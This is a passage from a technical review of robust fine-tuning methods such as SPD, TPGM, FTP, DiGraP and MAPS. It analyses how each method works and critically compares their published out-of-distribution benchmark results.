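Tian and colleagues derive the ratio r from projection. Projecting a deviation of length D̂ onto a ball of smaller radius γ removes the fraction 1 − γ/D̂ of it. Setting γ to the previous deviation's length D makes this fraction (D̂ − D)/D̂, which is r. A strength of 1 therefore projects onto the ball of radius D, so the layer can still change direction but can't move further from θ0 at that step. Strengths below 1 allow some growth, and strengths above 1 make the deviation shorter than it was before the step.

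They add that for strengths above 1 the effective radius lies between 0 and D. This fails if the deviation grows very quickly. With a strength of 2, a step that increases the deviation from 0.01 to 0.03 gives an effective radius of 0.03 − 2 × 0.02 = −0.01, which puts the layer on the opposite side of θ0. Such growth is plausible only in the first few steps, when deviations are tiny.

### SPD mainly acts against momentum

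The test and the ratio partly work against each other. A positive product means that descent on the current batch would bring the layer closer to θ0. A plain gradient step changes the squared deviation by

−2η g · (θ − θ0) + η²‖g‖²

When the product is positive, the first term is negative. Unless the step is large compared with the deviation, the first term outweighs the second, so the deviation shrinks, r is zero, and SPD does nothing. With plain SGD and small steps, SPD would hardly differ from vanilla fine-tuning.

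Under Adam, momentum can keep moving a layer outward after the gradient has reversed. With the same deviation of (0.3, 0.1) and gradient of (1, 0), a plain gradient step at a learning rate of 0.1 gives (0.2, 0.1), so there is no growth to remove. If momentum instead carries the first weight outward by 0.1, the deviation becomes (0.4, 0.1) and its length rises from 0.32 to 0.41. The ratio is about 0.23, so a strength of 1 scales the deviation back to about (0.31, 0.08). Adam's per-weight step sizes can also lengthen a deviation that plain descent would shorten.

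This fits the motivation Tian and colleagues give. Momentum helps an optimizer cross regions of higher loss in search of better minima. This is useful when training from scratch, but it may move a good pretrained network too far from its initial weights.

It also means that SPD offers no protection in the simplest case of feature distortion. In Kumar and colleagues' two-layer network, small gradient steps steadily raise the first feature weight, and the gradient never opposes this rise because each step reduces the loss on the fine-tuning data. SPD's test detects movement that has stopped reducing that loss, so SPD would never pull the layer back. The error would be as large as with vanilla fine-tuning, whereas L2-SP and a fixed cap both reduced it.

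### The first steps and noisy gradients

At the first step the deviation is zero, so SPD can't act. At the second, the deviation is only the result of the first step, so it hardly measures the layer's progress. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this and justify the test differently for early training. They treat it as a comparison of two successive gradients and argue that the gradients' inner product estimates the squared length of the average gradient minus the variance between batches. A pull would then indicate that noise outweighs the useful signal in that layer.

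The argument has two flaws. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so the deviation reflects the signs of the first gradient's entries but not their sizes. If the first two gradients are (1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.5), their inner product is positive. But the deviation after Adam's first step is proportional to (−1, −1), and its inner product with the second gradient is also positive, which meets SPD's test.

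The other flaw is statistical. For two independent gradients from the same distribution, the expected inner product is the squared length of the average gradient, with no variance term. The paper gets a variance term because it estimates the average from the same two samples, and that estimate is noisy. The weaker claim that noisier gradients have negative inner products more often is still true.

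Noise remains a problem later in training because each decision depends on a single batch. Suppose a layer has one weight, which has moved up and should continue, and its gradient averages −0.1. If the gradient is normally distributed across batches with a standard deviation of 1, it will be positive in 46% of them. The layer then meets the test at almost half the steps, although it is moving the right way. When momentum still carries the weight up at those steps, a strength of 1 cancels the growth.

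Kira gives a version of the test that would reduce this problem. It adds up the products over successive steps and pulls only when the running total is positive. If the products are −0.5, −0.2 and +0.3, the single-step test triggers a pull at the third step, but this version doesn't, because the running total is −0.4. However, it responds slowly. After a thousand steps of consistent progress, the total could stay negative long after the layer should have stopped.

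### Tuning, memory and the pretrained weights

SPD still has one setting to tune. Tian and colleagues recommend starting with a strength of 1 and used that value for DomainNet. For other tasks, they chose the strength by accuracy or loss on ID validation data:

| Task | Strength λ |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about images | 0.5 |
| Commonsense reasoning with LLaMA language models | 0.7 to 1.2 |
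| ImageNet classification | 1.4 |
| PASCAL-Context segmentation | 2.2 |

This range is narrow compared with the orders of magnitude people search to set an L2-SP strength. But ID validation predicts OOD accuracy no better here than in TPGM.

Like L2-SP and FTP, SPD needs a copy of the pretrained weights in memory. For a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each, the copy takes up 14 gigabytes.

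Finally, SPD assumes that a good solution lies close to θ0. Tian and colleagues expect it to work poorly for pretraining, where it would constrain layers that still need to change a lot. They also expect the gain to depend on how well the pretraining data covered both the new task and the shifted data. Their example is the quickdraw domain of DomainNet, which CLIP's pretraining data probably represents poorly. After fine-tuning on paintings, the network trained with SPD reached 6.4% accuracy on quickdraw, compared with 8.6% for the one trained without it.

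### The LoRA form

For very large models, people often use LoRA, which freezes each pretrained matrix W0 and trains a low-rank matrix added to it. The layer's weights are W = W0 + BA, where B is a tall matrix with few columns and A is a wide matrix with few rows. The deviation from the pretrained weights is BA, so a method that regularizes it needs no extra copy of W0.

Ordinary weight decay on A and B pulls BA toward zero and therefore W toward W0. Tian and colleagues conclude that under LoRA, L2-SP reduces to vanilla fine-tuning with AdamW. Both pull W toward W0, but they correspond to different penalties.

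In the scalar case, m = ba is a single number. Decay on the two factors adds the penalty (α/2)(b² + a²). For m = 4, the factors 4 and 1 give 8.5α, while 2 and 2 give 4α. For a given m, the penalty is smallest when the factors are equal in size, where it is α|m|. L2-SP on the product would give (α/2)m².

For matrices, the singular values σ_i take the place of |m|. They measure how strongly the matrix BA stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The smallest penalty on the factors for a given product is

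min (α/2)(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²) = α Σ_i σ_i

The factors B = UΣ^{1/2} and A = Σ^{1/2}Vᵀ reach this minimum, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of BA. No other factors do better, because the nuclear norm of BA, which is the sum of its singular values σ_i, is at most ‖B‖‖A‖, and this is at most (‖B‖² + ‖A‖²)/2. L2-SP on the full matrix would instead give a penalty of (α/2)Σ_i σ_i².

Suppose α = 1 and the task loss is half the squared distance from a target deviation with singular values of 10 and 0.5. L2-SP halves both, to 5 and 0.25. The nuclear norm penalty subtracts 1 from each and stops at zero, giving 9 and 0. Decaying the factors therefore tends to keep a few large changes and remove small ones, much as L1-SP does with individual weights.

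This difference isn't visible in a single decay step, which multiplies A and B by 1 − ηα and so shrinks BA uniformly by a fraction of about 2ηα, as L2-SP of twice the strength would. But the task gradient also acts through the factors. When both factors are small, changing either has little effect on their product, so small singular values grow slowly. The correspondence with the nuclear norm is exact for a penalty in the loss. But AdamW applies the decay directly to the weights, so Adam's rescaling of the gradients changes where the weights settle, as it does for L2-SP.

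The decay in such baselines can be negligible. For fine-tuning on image questions, Tian and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Each step then removes one ten-millionth of each factor, or about 1% over 100,000 steps. A LoRA baseline with these settings provides little evidence of how well L2-SP would work at a useful strength.

Under LoRA, SPD replaces θ0 with zero and treats A and B as separate layers. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix W, the gradients for B and A are GAᵀ and BᵀG. The inner product of each factor with its own gradient then equals the inner product of G with BA, so SPD's test always gives both factors the same decision it would give the full deviation.

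The size of the pull on the factors does not carry over to their product. A strength of 1 returns each factor to its previous length, but the product can still grow if the factors become better aligned. For example, with factors that all have length 1, the row (1, 0) times the column (0, 1) is 0, while the same row times the column (1, 0) is 1.

*LARGO* (2025) argues that existing robustness methods were not designed for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA, and proposes a form of gradient projection for this setting.

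### Directional gradient projection

Directional gradient projection (DiGraP), a 2025 method from the same research group, changes the gradient before the optimizer uses it instead of pulling the weights back afterward. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* treats fine-tuning as having two objectives, a low task loss and a small distance from θ0. These conflict when following the task gradient g downhill would increase the distance, which happens when g · (θ − θ0) is negative. SPD uses the opposite test, pulling the weights back when this product is positive.

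In a conflict, DiGraP removes a fraction ω of the part of the gradient that lies along the deviation d = θ − θ0:

g − ω (g · d/‖d‖²) d

For a deviation of (0.3, 0.1) and a gradient of (−1, 0), the part of the gradient along the deviation is (−0.9, −0.3). Subtracting ω times this part with ω = 1 leaves (−0.1, 0.3), which is perpendicular to the deviation, so a small step changes the deviation's direction but not the layer's distance from θ0. With ω = 0.5, the remaining gradient is (−0.55, 0.15), and the layer still moves away from θ0, but more slowly than with the full gradient. The subtraction is equivalent to L2-SP with a strength that changes with each layer and step, and is 3ω in this example.

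DiGraP starts ω at 0 for every layer and learns it by gradient descent, because the layers could hardly leave θ0 if ω were 1 from the start. After a step in which DiGraP restrained a layer, ω rises if the next gradient points against the layer's outward movement and falls if it supports further movement. This is roughly the SPD test, but DiGraP uses it to adjust the strength ω gradually, which smooths the decision over many batches much as Kira's running total would.

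The paper's printed algorithm reverses the two branches. It leaves the gradient unchanged when there is a conflict and projects it otherwise, which would slow a layer's return to θ0. The description in the text fits the method's purpose, so this is probably a misprint.

The evidence that learning ω helps is weak. On a version of DomainNet where a vision-language model has to say what is in each image, average OOD accuracy was 61.2% with a learned ω, compared with 60.1% to 60.8% for three fixed values. But learning ω requires choosing a learning rate for it. Across five learning rates, OOD accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 61.2%, so the worst learned version did slightly worse than every fixed one. ID accuracy hardly changed, which supports the claim that the learning rate is easy to tune but also means that ID validation can't reliably identify the best value.

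DiGraP helps less when the shift is large. After fine-tuning on questions about images, it averaged 38.8% on three datasets from entirely different sources, compared with 37.8% for vanilla fine-tuning and 42.0% for FTP. FTP's higher average came with much lower ID accuracy. The paper attributes DiGraP's result to its weaker regularization and leaves the balance between ID and far-OOD accuracy to future work.

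DiGraP and SPD use opposite tests but have almost the same published scores on this task. Both reach 87.4% on ID questions, and their averages over nine shifted datasets are 63.5% and 63.6%. The listed batch sizes differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no reason to think the direction of the test matters much when fine-tuning with LoRA.

### Different strengths for different parts of a network

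SPD selects layers through its test but uses the same strength for all. In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this unsuitable for robot control. They worked with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Such a model typically starts from a pretrained vision-language model, which in their case consists of two image networks (DINOv2 and SigLIP) followed by a language model.

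Their method, MAPS, keeps SPD's test and deviation ratio but lowers the strength in equal steps from the first vision layer to the last language layer:

λ_k = λ_max(1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1))

where k is the position of the layer and K the number of layers. With five layers and a maximum of 0.5, the strengths are 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. New parts without pretrained values, such as the one that outputs movements, get a strength of 0.

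Huang and colleagues chose this order after freezing different parts of the network. In the SimplerEnv simulation, freezing the whole language model reduced success to almost zero, while freezing DINOv2, an image network, raised average success on shifted tasks from 8.9% to 33.6%. MAPS reached 35.8%, and SPD-style regularization with a single strength reached only 13.6%. Freezing DINOv2 therefore gave most of MAPS's gain over vanilla fine-tuning without any pull toward θ0. Huang and colleagues prefer a pull because the best parts to freeze differed between benchmarks.

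They also compared strength schedules on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Schedule | Maximum strength | ID | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 80 | 1.5 |
| Constant | 2 | 67 | 1.0 |
| Constant | 3 | 51 | 0.0 |
| Linear (MAPS) | 0.5 | 88 | 4.75 |
| Linear (MAPS) | 2 | 84 | 3.0 |
| Linear (MAPS) | 3 | 88 | 2.25 |

The constant schedule is plain SPD, and its ID success fell steeply as the strength rose. A selective test therefore doesn't always prevent the underfitting that Tian and colleagues blame on uniform penalties. The OOD differences are less informative because nearly every attempt failed. The paper is also inconsistent, since another table lists the results for the linear schedule with a strength of 3 as those of regularization with a single strength.

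On a real robot arm, MAPS raised the success rate on four shifted tasks to 52.5%, from 25% with vanilla fine-tuning. These figures are calculated from the results for each task, though the paper prints an average of 22.5% for vanilla fine-tuning. Each figure is based on 40 attempts, and the comparison doesn't include plain SPD.

Unlike the MAPS schedule, DiGraP learned to regularize the early vision layers less than the later ones. The DiGraP paper suggests that this helps preserve basic visual features, but a weaker penalty allows more movement. A more likely explanation is that the early layers tended to move outward less, so there was less movement to restrain.

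*Robustness Preserving Fine-tuning using Neuron Importance* replaces the gradient test with a score for how important each neuron is to the fine-tuning dataset, and uses these scores to decide where to apply the penalty. The selection is therefore finer than SPD's, which treats all the weights in a layer alike.

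## Results on out-of-distribution benchmarks

Most published comparisons of these methods come from a group around Junjiao Tian and Zsolt Kira at Georgia Tech, who introduced TPGM and FTP in 2023 and SPD in 2024. The later papers reuse earlier results. The FTP paper copies its DomainNet baselines from the TPGM paper, and the ImageNet and segmentation baselines in the SPD paper are identical to those in the FTP paper. An L2-SP score that appears in two of these papers was therefore measured only once.

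The papers also tend to highlight relative gains, which look large when the baseline is low. For example, TPGM's 22% improvement on DomainNet sketches is a rise from 31.8% to 38.8%, or 7 points. Gains below are in percentage points.

### DomainNet with ResNet-50 networks

In the TPGM paper, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP network and a MoCo-v3 network on all 111,000 DomainNet photographs, and the CLIP network again on a tenth of them. They averaged accuracy over sketches, paintings, infographics and clipart. The FTP results come from the later paper by Tian and colleagues. Partial fusion, one of the baselines, trains only the head and the batch-normalization layers.

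| Method | CLIP, ID | CLIP, OOD | MoCo-v3, ID | MoCo-v3, OOD | CLIP with 10% of data, ID | CLIP with 10% of data, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 80.9 | 34.2 | 82.0 | 34.5 | 57.4 | 19.1 |
| Linear probing | 52.6 | 21.3 | 73.0 | 26.6 | 47.2 | 18.8 |
| Partial fusion | 78.3 | 36.7 | 78.3 | 30.3 | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| LP-FT | 80.8 | 36.8 | 82.9 | 36.8 | 64.1 | 23.6 |
| L2-SP | 82.1 | 38.3 | 81.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 | 23.0 |
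| MARS-SP | 77.2 | 28.2 | 81.9 | 36.5 | 52.5 | 16.3 |
| TPGM | 83.6 | 39.7 | 82.7 | 36.9 | 73.2 | 30.4 |
| FTP | 84.2 | 39.9 | 82.2 | 37.6 | 72.9 | 29.8 |

With the CLIP network and all the data, L2-SP improved OOD accuracy by 4.1 points over vanilla fine-tuning, and TPGM improved it by 5.5. Both improved ID accuracy too. TPGM's lead over L2-SP comes entirely from infographics, where it scored 28.7% and L2-SP scored 23.0%. On the other three domains together, the two methods were within a tenth of a point.

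That lead also depends on the norm. Tian and colleagues tried TPGM with both Euclidean and MARS projection and reported the better one in each setting. With Euclidean projection, TPGM reached 38.1% on the CLIP network and 35.7% on the MoCo-v3 one, slightly below L2-SP both times. The two norms gave the same ID accuracy on the MoCo-v3 network, 81.7%, so ID accuracy alone would have been no reason to choose MARS there.

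Tuning was also uneven. TPGM had its own search over five learning rates, which selected 0.01 for the CLIP network. L2-SP and MARS-SP were run at 0.001, the best learning rate for vanilla fine-tuning, with three strengths or radii each. A method that restrains the weights can often tolerate larger learning rates, so L2-SP might have done better with its own learning-rate search.

The poor MARS-SP result on the CLIP network is probably due to poor tuning. A cap with a large enough radius has no effect, which makes the method identical to vanilla fine-tuning. A thorough search should have found a radius that about matched vanilla fine-tuning's ID accuracy, but the best of the three radii was almost four points worse.

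On the MoCo-v3 network, LP-FT and all the methods that train every layer while limiting distance from the pretrained weights had OOD accuracy between 36.2% and 37.6%. TPGM and LP-FT were nearly tied. TPGM's figure includes the smoothing of neighbouring radii that Tian and colleagues added to fix underfitting. Without smoothing, TPGM's ID accuracy fell by a percentage point and its OOD accuracy rose to 37.3%.

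With only a tenth of the photographs, TPGM beat vanilla fine-tuning by 11.3 points OOD and 15.8 points ID. The ID gain was larger, so much of what TPGM prevented was ordinary overfitting. Partial fusion came within half a point of TPGM OOD and slightly beat FTP, so in this setting learned caps had little advantage over freezing most of the network. But partial fusion was three points behind TPGM with the full dataset, and it did worse than vanilla fine-tuning on the MoCo-v3 network.

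Linear probing did badly in all three settings, whereas it beat fine-tuning in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues. On the CLIP network, it classified only 52.6% of the photographs correctly, so the frozen features or the head's training did not fit even the in-distribution task.

FTP and TPGM were within 0.8 points of each other OOD in every setting. The comparison is slightly confounded, because the TPGM paper lists Adam as its optimizer and the FTP paper lists SGD. However, the TPGM paper's best learning rate for vanilla fine-tuning of the MoCo-v3 network, 0.05, would be extremely high for Adam, so its mention of Adam may be a mistake.

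### ImageNet with CLIP transformers

All three papers fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B on ImageNet, starting the head from the zero-shot classifier. Their published OOD averages are not comparable because the TPGM paper counts ImageNet-V2 as ID, while the other two count it as OOD. The table therefore shows averages recalculated over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch for all three papers. The last column also includes V2, as in the FTP and SPD papers.

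| Method | ImageNet, TPGM paper | A, R, Sketch, TPGM paper | ImageNet, FTP and SPD papers | A, R, Sketch, FTP and SPD papers | With V2, FTP and SPD papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67.7 | 44.3 | 67.7 | 44.3 | 48.6 |
| Vanilla | 84.2 | 40.6 | 83.7 | 36.7 | 46.0 |
| Linear probing | 78.0 | 41.4 | 78.3 | 42.5 | 48.8 |
| LP-FT | 83.5 | 40.2 | 83.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| L2-SP | 84.1 | 40.4 | 83.4 | 37.0 | 46.1 |
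| FTP | | | 84.2 | 41.3 | 49.7 |
| SPD | | | 84.2 | 41.9 | 50.1 |
| TPGM | 84.2 | 48.6 | | | |
| WiSE-FT | 82.1 | 50.7 | 80.9 | 50.2 | 55.8 |
| TPGM-C | 82.4 | 51.4 | | | |
| WiSE-FT on FTP | | | 82.6 | 50.3 | 56.2 |
| WiSE-FT on SPD | | | 81.7 | 50.9 | 56.5 |

Two entries in the last column differ from the published ones. The FTP and SPD papers print 46.98 for vanilla fine-tuning and 55.58 for WiSE-FT, but their own columns average 45.95 and 55.80. With the corrected figures, L2-SP was 0.1 points better than vanilla fine-tuning, rather than almost a point worse.

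FTP and SPD beat the zero-shot network only when the average includes V2, and otherwise fall 2 to 3 points short. V2 is a near-copy of ImageNet, so any kind of fine-tuning gains a lot on it, and those gains mask losses on the more distant sets. On those sets, FTP and SPD recovered more than half, but not all, of what vanilla fine-tuning had lost.

The baselines are a bigger problem for comparisons across papers. Vanilla fine-tuning scored 40.6% on the three distant sets in the TPGM paper and 36.7% in the other two, although all three papers used the same starting network, the same number of passes through the data and much the same augmentation. The batch size differed (512 and 256), and the FTP and SPD papers randomly skipped layers during training. SPD's 41.9% is only 1.3 points above the stronger vanilla baseline. The ImageNet tables in the FTP and SPD papers omit TPGM, so they don't show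 whether its successors match it.

WiSE-FT and TPGM did far better than the other methods. In the TPGM paper, WiSE-FT with the recommended ratio of 0.5 gained 10 points on the distant sets and lost 2.1 on ImageNet, while TPGM gained 8 and lost almost nothing. Both did better on the distant sets than either the pretrained or the fine-tuned network, so they did more than restore the robustness lost in fine-tuning. In this experiment TPGM, like WiSE-FT, moved the weights back toward their pretrained values only once, after training.

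For a fairer comparison between the two, Tian and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the radii, which lowers ID accuracy to about the level of WiSE-FT. This variant, TPGM-C, beat WiSE-FT by 0.7 points on the distant sets and 0.3 on ImageNet. When they varied the penalty and the WiSE-FT ratio over a wide range, TPGM had better OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy. The larger CLIP ViT-L gave similar results:

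| Method | ImageNet | A, R, Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 75.0 | 60.7 |
| Vanilla | 87.2 | 58.2 |
| TPGM | 87.0 | 66.0 |
| WiSE-FT | 85.3 | 66.2 |
| TPGM-C | 86.0 | 66.9 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from scaling back the weights at all, and separate radii add less than a point.

One can also apply WiSE-FT to a network trained with FTP or SPD. Compared with WiSE-FT on a vanilla network, this added 1.7 points on ImageNet for FTP and 0.8 for SPD, but only 0.0 for FTP and 0.6 for SPD on the distant sets. The FTP paper tried nine mixing ratios and chose the one with the best average performance. That choice requires labelled shifted data, which others may not have, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

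### Fine-tuning on each DomainNet domain

To test SPD, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B on each of the six DomainNet domains in turn and tested it on the other five. They trained for 60 epochs with a regularization strength of 1 for every domain. The table gives OOD accuracy, with the final deviation from the pretrained weights in brackets.

| Fine-tuned on | Vanilla | L2-SP | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
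| Photographs | 39.3 (1.53) | 37.3 (0.70) | 45.9 (0.51) |
| Clipart | 36.4 (0.83) | 36.5 (0.70) | 41.4 (0.40) |
| Paintings | 35.5 (0.81) | 33.6 (0.67) | 39.6 (0.38) |
| Sketches | 34.3 (0.95) | 35.8 (0.67) | 39.4 (0.40) |
| Quickdraw | 5.1 (1.72) | 5.6 (0.77) | 16.7 (0.58) |
| Infographics | 34.5 (0.85) | 34.9 (0.70) | 40.8 (0.36) |

The SPD paper prints 36.92 for SPD after fine-tuning on paintings, but the five scores average 39.62, so two digits probably changed places.

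SPD had higher OOD accuracy than vanilla fine-tuning for every training domain, by 4.1 to 11.6 points. It also improved ID accuracy on five of the six domains, by 1.5 to 3.7 points. These results are the most consistent evidence for SPD because they don't depend on a lucky choice of training domain. L2-SP averaged slightly below vanilla fine-tuning, with gains on four domains and losses on two.

Quickdraw is the exception on ID accuracy, which fell from 68.7% to 66.8% under SPD. OOD accuracy more than tripled, but from a very low base. A network fine-tuned on these crude drawings correctly classified 3.1% of photographs after vanilla training and 18.7% with SPD. SPD prevented a near-total loss of accuracy on photographs, but the network is still useless for classifying them.

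The experiment doesn't isolate the value of selecting layers. L2-SP left a larger deviation than SPD in all six cases, and its ID accuracy was lower than vanilla fine-tuning's in five, with drops of 2.5 points on photographs and 6.5 on quickdraw. A weaker penalty would have avoided those drops, and a stronger one would have matched SPD's deviation.

The table has no zero-shot row, although CLIP could easily provide one, so readers can't tell how much of the pretrained accuracy on each domain SPD retained. The averages also include quickdraw, which the ResNet experiments left out. For the network fine-tuned on photographs, excluding quickdraw raises the vanilla average from 39.3% to 47.0% and the SPD average from 45.9% to 54.5%.

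### Segmentation of degraded photographs

On PASCAL-Context, the FTP and SPD papers fine-tuned a Swin-Tiny transformer, pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, along with a randomly initialized decoder. Scores are the mean overlap with the correct regions, in percent. The degraded average covers four kinds of degradation, each at five levels of severity. Adapters are small trainable modules inside a frozen network, and BitFit trains mainly the bias terms. Layer-wise learning-rate decay uses smaller learning rates for lower layers.

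| Method | Clean | Degraded average | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 66.0 | 44.0 | 23.2 |
| MARS-SP | 66.2 | 43.6 | 21.8 |
| BitFit | 70.3 | 52.6 | 30.6 |
| Layer-wise learning-rate decay | 72.1 | 54.5 | 37.3 |
| Adapters | 71.9 | 56.5 | 37.4 |
| L2-SP | 73.5 | 56.7 | 39.1 |
| TPGM | 72.6 | 57.0 | 38.6 |
| FTP | 73.8 | 58.5 | 40.3 |
| SPD | 74.3 | 60.1 | 44.2 |

L2-SP did well on degraded images, where it gained 12.7 points compared with SPD's 16.1 and scored about the same as TPGM. More than half of SPD's remaining lead over FTP comes from noise alone.

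The vanilla baseline was weak. Nearly every other method beat it by at least four points even on clean images, including those that only train fewer weights or take smaller steps in the lower layers. All the methods used a learning rate of 0.0001, which may suit a randomly initialized decoder but seems too high for the pretrained layers. Layer-wise decay corrected most of the damage without regularizing toward the pretrained weights. Part of SPD's headline gain of 36.5% therefore comes from the baseline's badly chosen learning rate.

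Some of the benefit is specific to degraded images, though. The gap between clean and degraded scores was 22.0 points for vanilla fine-tuning, 16.8 for L2-SP and 14.2 for SPD.

The FTP paper also covers two other tasks on the same images. In segmenting human body parts, FTP averaged 52.1% on degraded images, against 51.0% for TPGM, 50.4% for layer-wise decay, 49.1% for L2-SP and 46.6% for vanilla fine-tuning. In estimating surface orientation, FTP had an error of 20.48, against 20.54 for layer-wise decay, 20.57 for L2-SP, 20.82 for TPGM and 23.48 for vanilla fine-tuning. On that task, learning a radius for every layer was hardly better than the much simpler alternatives.

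### Questions about images and commonsense reasoning

For questions about images, the SPD paper used LoRA to fine-tune PaliGemma, a three-billion-weight vision-language model, on the VQAv2 dataset. Six of the nine shifted test sets are variants of VQAv2 with altered images, reworded questions, different answer frequencies or deliberately hard questions. The other three use data from other sources, such as photographs taken by blind people. The table shows the average result for each group.

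| Method | VQAv2 (ID) | Six near sets | Three far sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.4 | 45.7 | 20.1 |
| Linear probing | 78.2 | 67.4 | 30.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 71.4 | 63.3 | 33.9 |
| LP-FT | 86.0 | 73.4 | 31.2 |
| Vanilla | 86.3 | 75.1 | 37.8 |
| SPD | 87.4 | 75.9 | 38.9 |

Unlike on ImageNet, vanilla fine-tuning improved accuracy on all nine shifted sets, usually by a wide margin. The pretrained model was not yet good at the task, so it had little robustness to protect. WiSE-FT, the strongest simple method on ImageNet, lost about 12 points on the near sets and 4 on the far ones, because moving the weights back toward the pretrained model discards useful learning. SPD gained about a point on both ID and OOD sets, which suggests slightly better training rather than better handling of shifts.

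The language experiments in the SPD paper do not test OOD accuracy, because Tian and colleagues trained LLaMA models on Commonsense-170K, which consists of training data from eight reasoning benchmarks, and tested them on the same eight. On the 7-billion-weight model, SPD raised the average score from 70.8 to 76.1 and from 72.3 to 76.5 with two kinds of adapter, and from 74.7 to 77.8 with LoRA. On the 13-billion-weight model, it raised the average from 80.5 to 82.2 with LoRA.

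These ID gains are sizeable, but the baselines came from an earlier paper, and SPD had a regularization strength to tune on validation data. The larger model's baseline score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible story endings, also looks wrong. The table lists 80.5 for the baseline and 92.0 with SPD, but the baseline's printed average requires a score of about 90.5, so the gain was probably 1.5 points, not 11.5.

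### Why results for L2-SP vary

L2-SP's out-of-distribution results range from among the best of any method to no better than vanilla fine-tuning. Its gain was largest where the papers report a fairly strong penalty.

| Experiment | Network | Strength α | OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, all data | CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.01 | +4.1 |
| DomainNet, all data | MoCo-v3 ResNet-50 | 0.001 | +1.8 |
| PASCAL-Context segmentation | Swin-Tiny | 0.0005 | +12.7 |
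| PASCAL-Context body parts | Swin-Tiny | 0.0001 | +2.6 |
| ImageNet, FTP paper | CLIP ViT-B | 0.00001 | +0.1 |

Architecture alone can't explain the pattern, because Swin-Tiny is also a transformer. The strength of the penalty is a more likely explanation. In a separate sweep on DomainNet clipart, α = 0.00001 left the deviation of a CLIP transformer almost unchanged, at 0.58 instead of 0.59. The L2-SP run on ImageNet may therefore have been nearly identical to vanilla fine-tuning. The TPGM paper tried only three strengths there, from 0.00001 to 0.001, and tuning by ID accuracy wouldn't favor a stronger penalty that protected only OOD accuracy.

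The penalty's strength doesn't fully explain the results either, since no value of α in the same clipart sweep raised OOD accuracy by more than half a point. Tian and colleagues suggest that L2-SP conflicts with the usual training recipe for transformers, which softens the labels, blends pairs of images, pastes parts of one image into another and applies a weight decay of 0.1. These measures already reduce overfitting, which leaves less for a penalty to correct. The weight decay also pulls weights toward zero, while L2-SP pulls them toward θ0. With the settings in the FTP paper, the decay alone would shrink a weight by about 14% over the ImageNet run. The PASCAL-Context experiments used a decay a thousand times weaker.

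But SPD substantially improved OOD accuracy on DomainNet under the same recipe, so the recipe still left room for improvement. The published experiments don't vary the recipe, the regularization strength and the learning rate separately, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

### Tests by other researchers and later papers

The broadest independent test is ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark by Hwang and colleagues at MIT. It includes WiSE-FT and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the weighted form of L2-SP, but not L2-SP itself, TPGM, FTP or SPD. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the ImageNet variants not used for fine-tuning, for four of the 15 pretrained networks they tested.

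| Method | ViT-B, ImageNet only | ViT-B, ImageNet-21K with augmentation | ViT-B, OpenAI CLIP | ResNet-50, ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −5.2 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −11.2 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −5.1 |
| EWC | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.7 | −8.9 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | +1.2 |

EWC retained more robustness than vanilla fine-tuning on all 13 vision transformers but less on both ResNets, the reverse of the pattern for L2-SP in the Georgia Tech experiments. WiSE-FT retained more than vanilla fine-tuning on all 15 networks. On the four networks pretrained on very large image-text collections, where vanilla fine-tuning reduced robustness the most, EWC lost less than WiSE-FT, and linear probing lost less than either. Regularizing toward the pretrained weights during training can therefore work better than averaging the weights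 afterward when fine-tuning greatly reduces robustness.

*LARGO*, which proposes a competing method, reports worse results for TPGM on ViT-S, a smaller vision transformer. On DomainNet, TPGM averaged 32.8% OOD, compared with 33.4% for full fine-tuning and 34.3% for LARGO. On ImageNet, it averaged 30.5%, compared with 33.7% for full fine-tuning and 35.0% for LARGO. TPGM's gains therefore don't automatically carry over to a new setting. The results are weaker evidence that TPGM fails there, because researchers seldom tune baselines as carefully as their own methods. *LARGO* also describes FTP as sharing its constraints across layers, but FTP learns a separate radius for each layer. If the code followed that description, its FTP baseline would be a different method.

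*RoFt-Mol* (2025) tested fine-tuning methods on models that predict properties of molecules. In one setting, the test molecules had different core structures from the training molecules. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance in percent that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Averaged over eight datasets, L2-SP scored 69.5, LP-FT 70.5 and WiSE-FT 71.6. About three quarters of the gap between L2-SP and WiSE-FT comes from a single dataset, where L2-SP scored 61.6 and WiSE-FT 74.4. On the other seven, WiSE-FT scored 0.6 points higher on average.

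*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tracked accuracy during fine-tuning on DomainNet and found that OOD accuracy rose at first and then levelled off instead of falling. The level was similar for all the fine-tuning strategies it compared except linear probing. This is a reason to expect small differences between methods in some settings, because limiting how far weights move prevents little harm if continued training does not lower OOD accuracy.

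Research on visual question answering has only recently begun to compare these methods. According to *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, earlier robustness studies in this area mainly compared different pretrained networks. The *FRAMES-VQA* benchmark (2025) evaluates fine-tuning methods under shifts in images, questions, or both. Its baselines include FTP, SPD, WiSE-FT and LP-FT.

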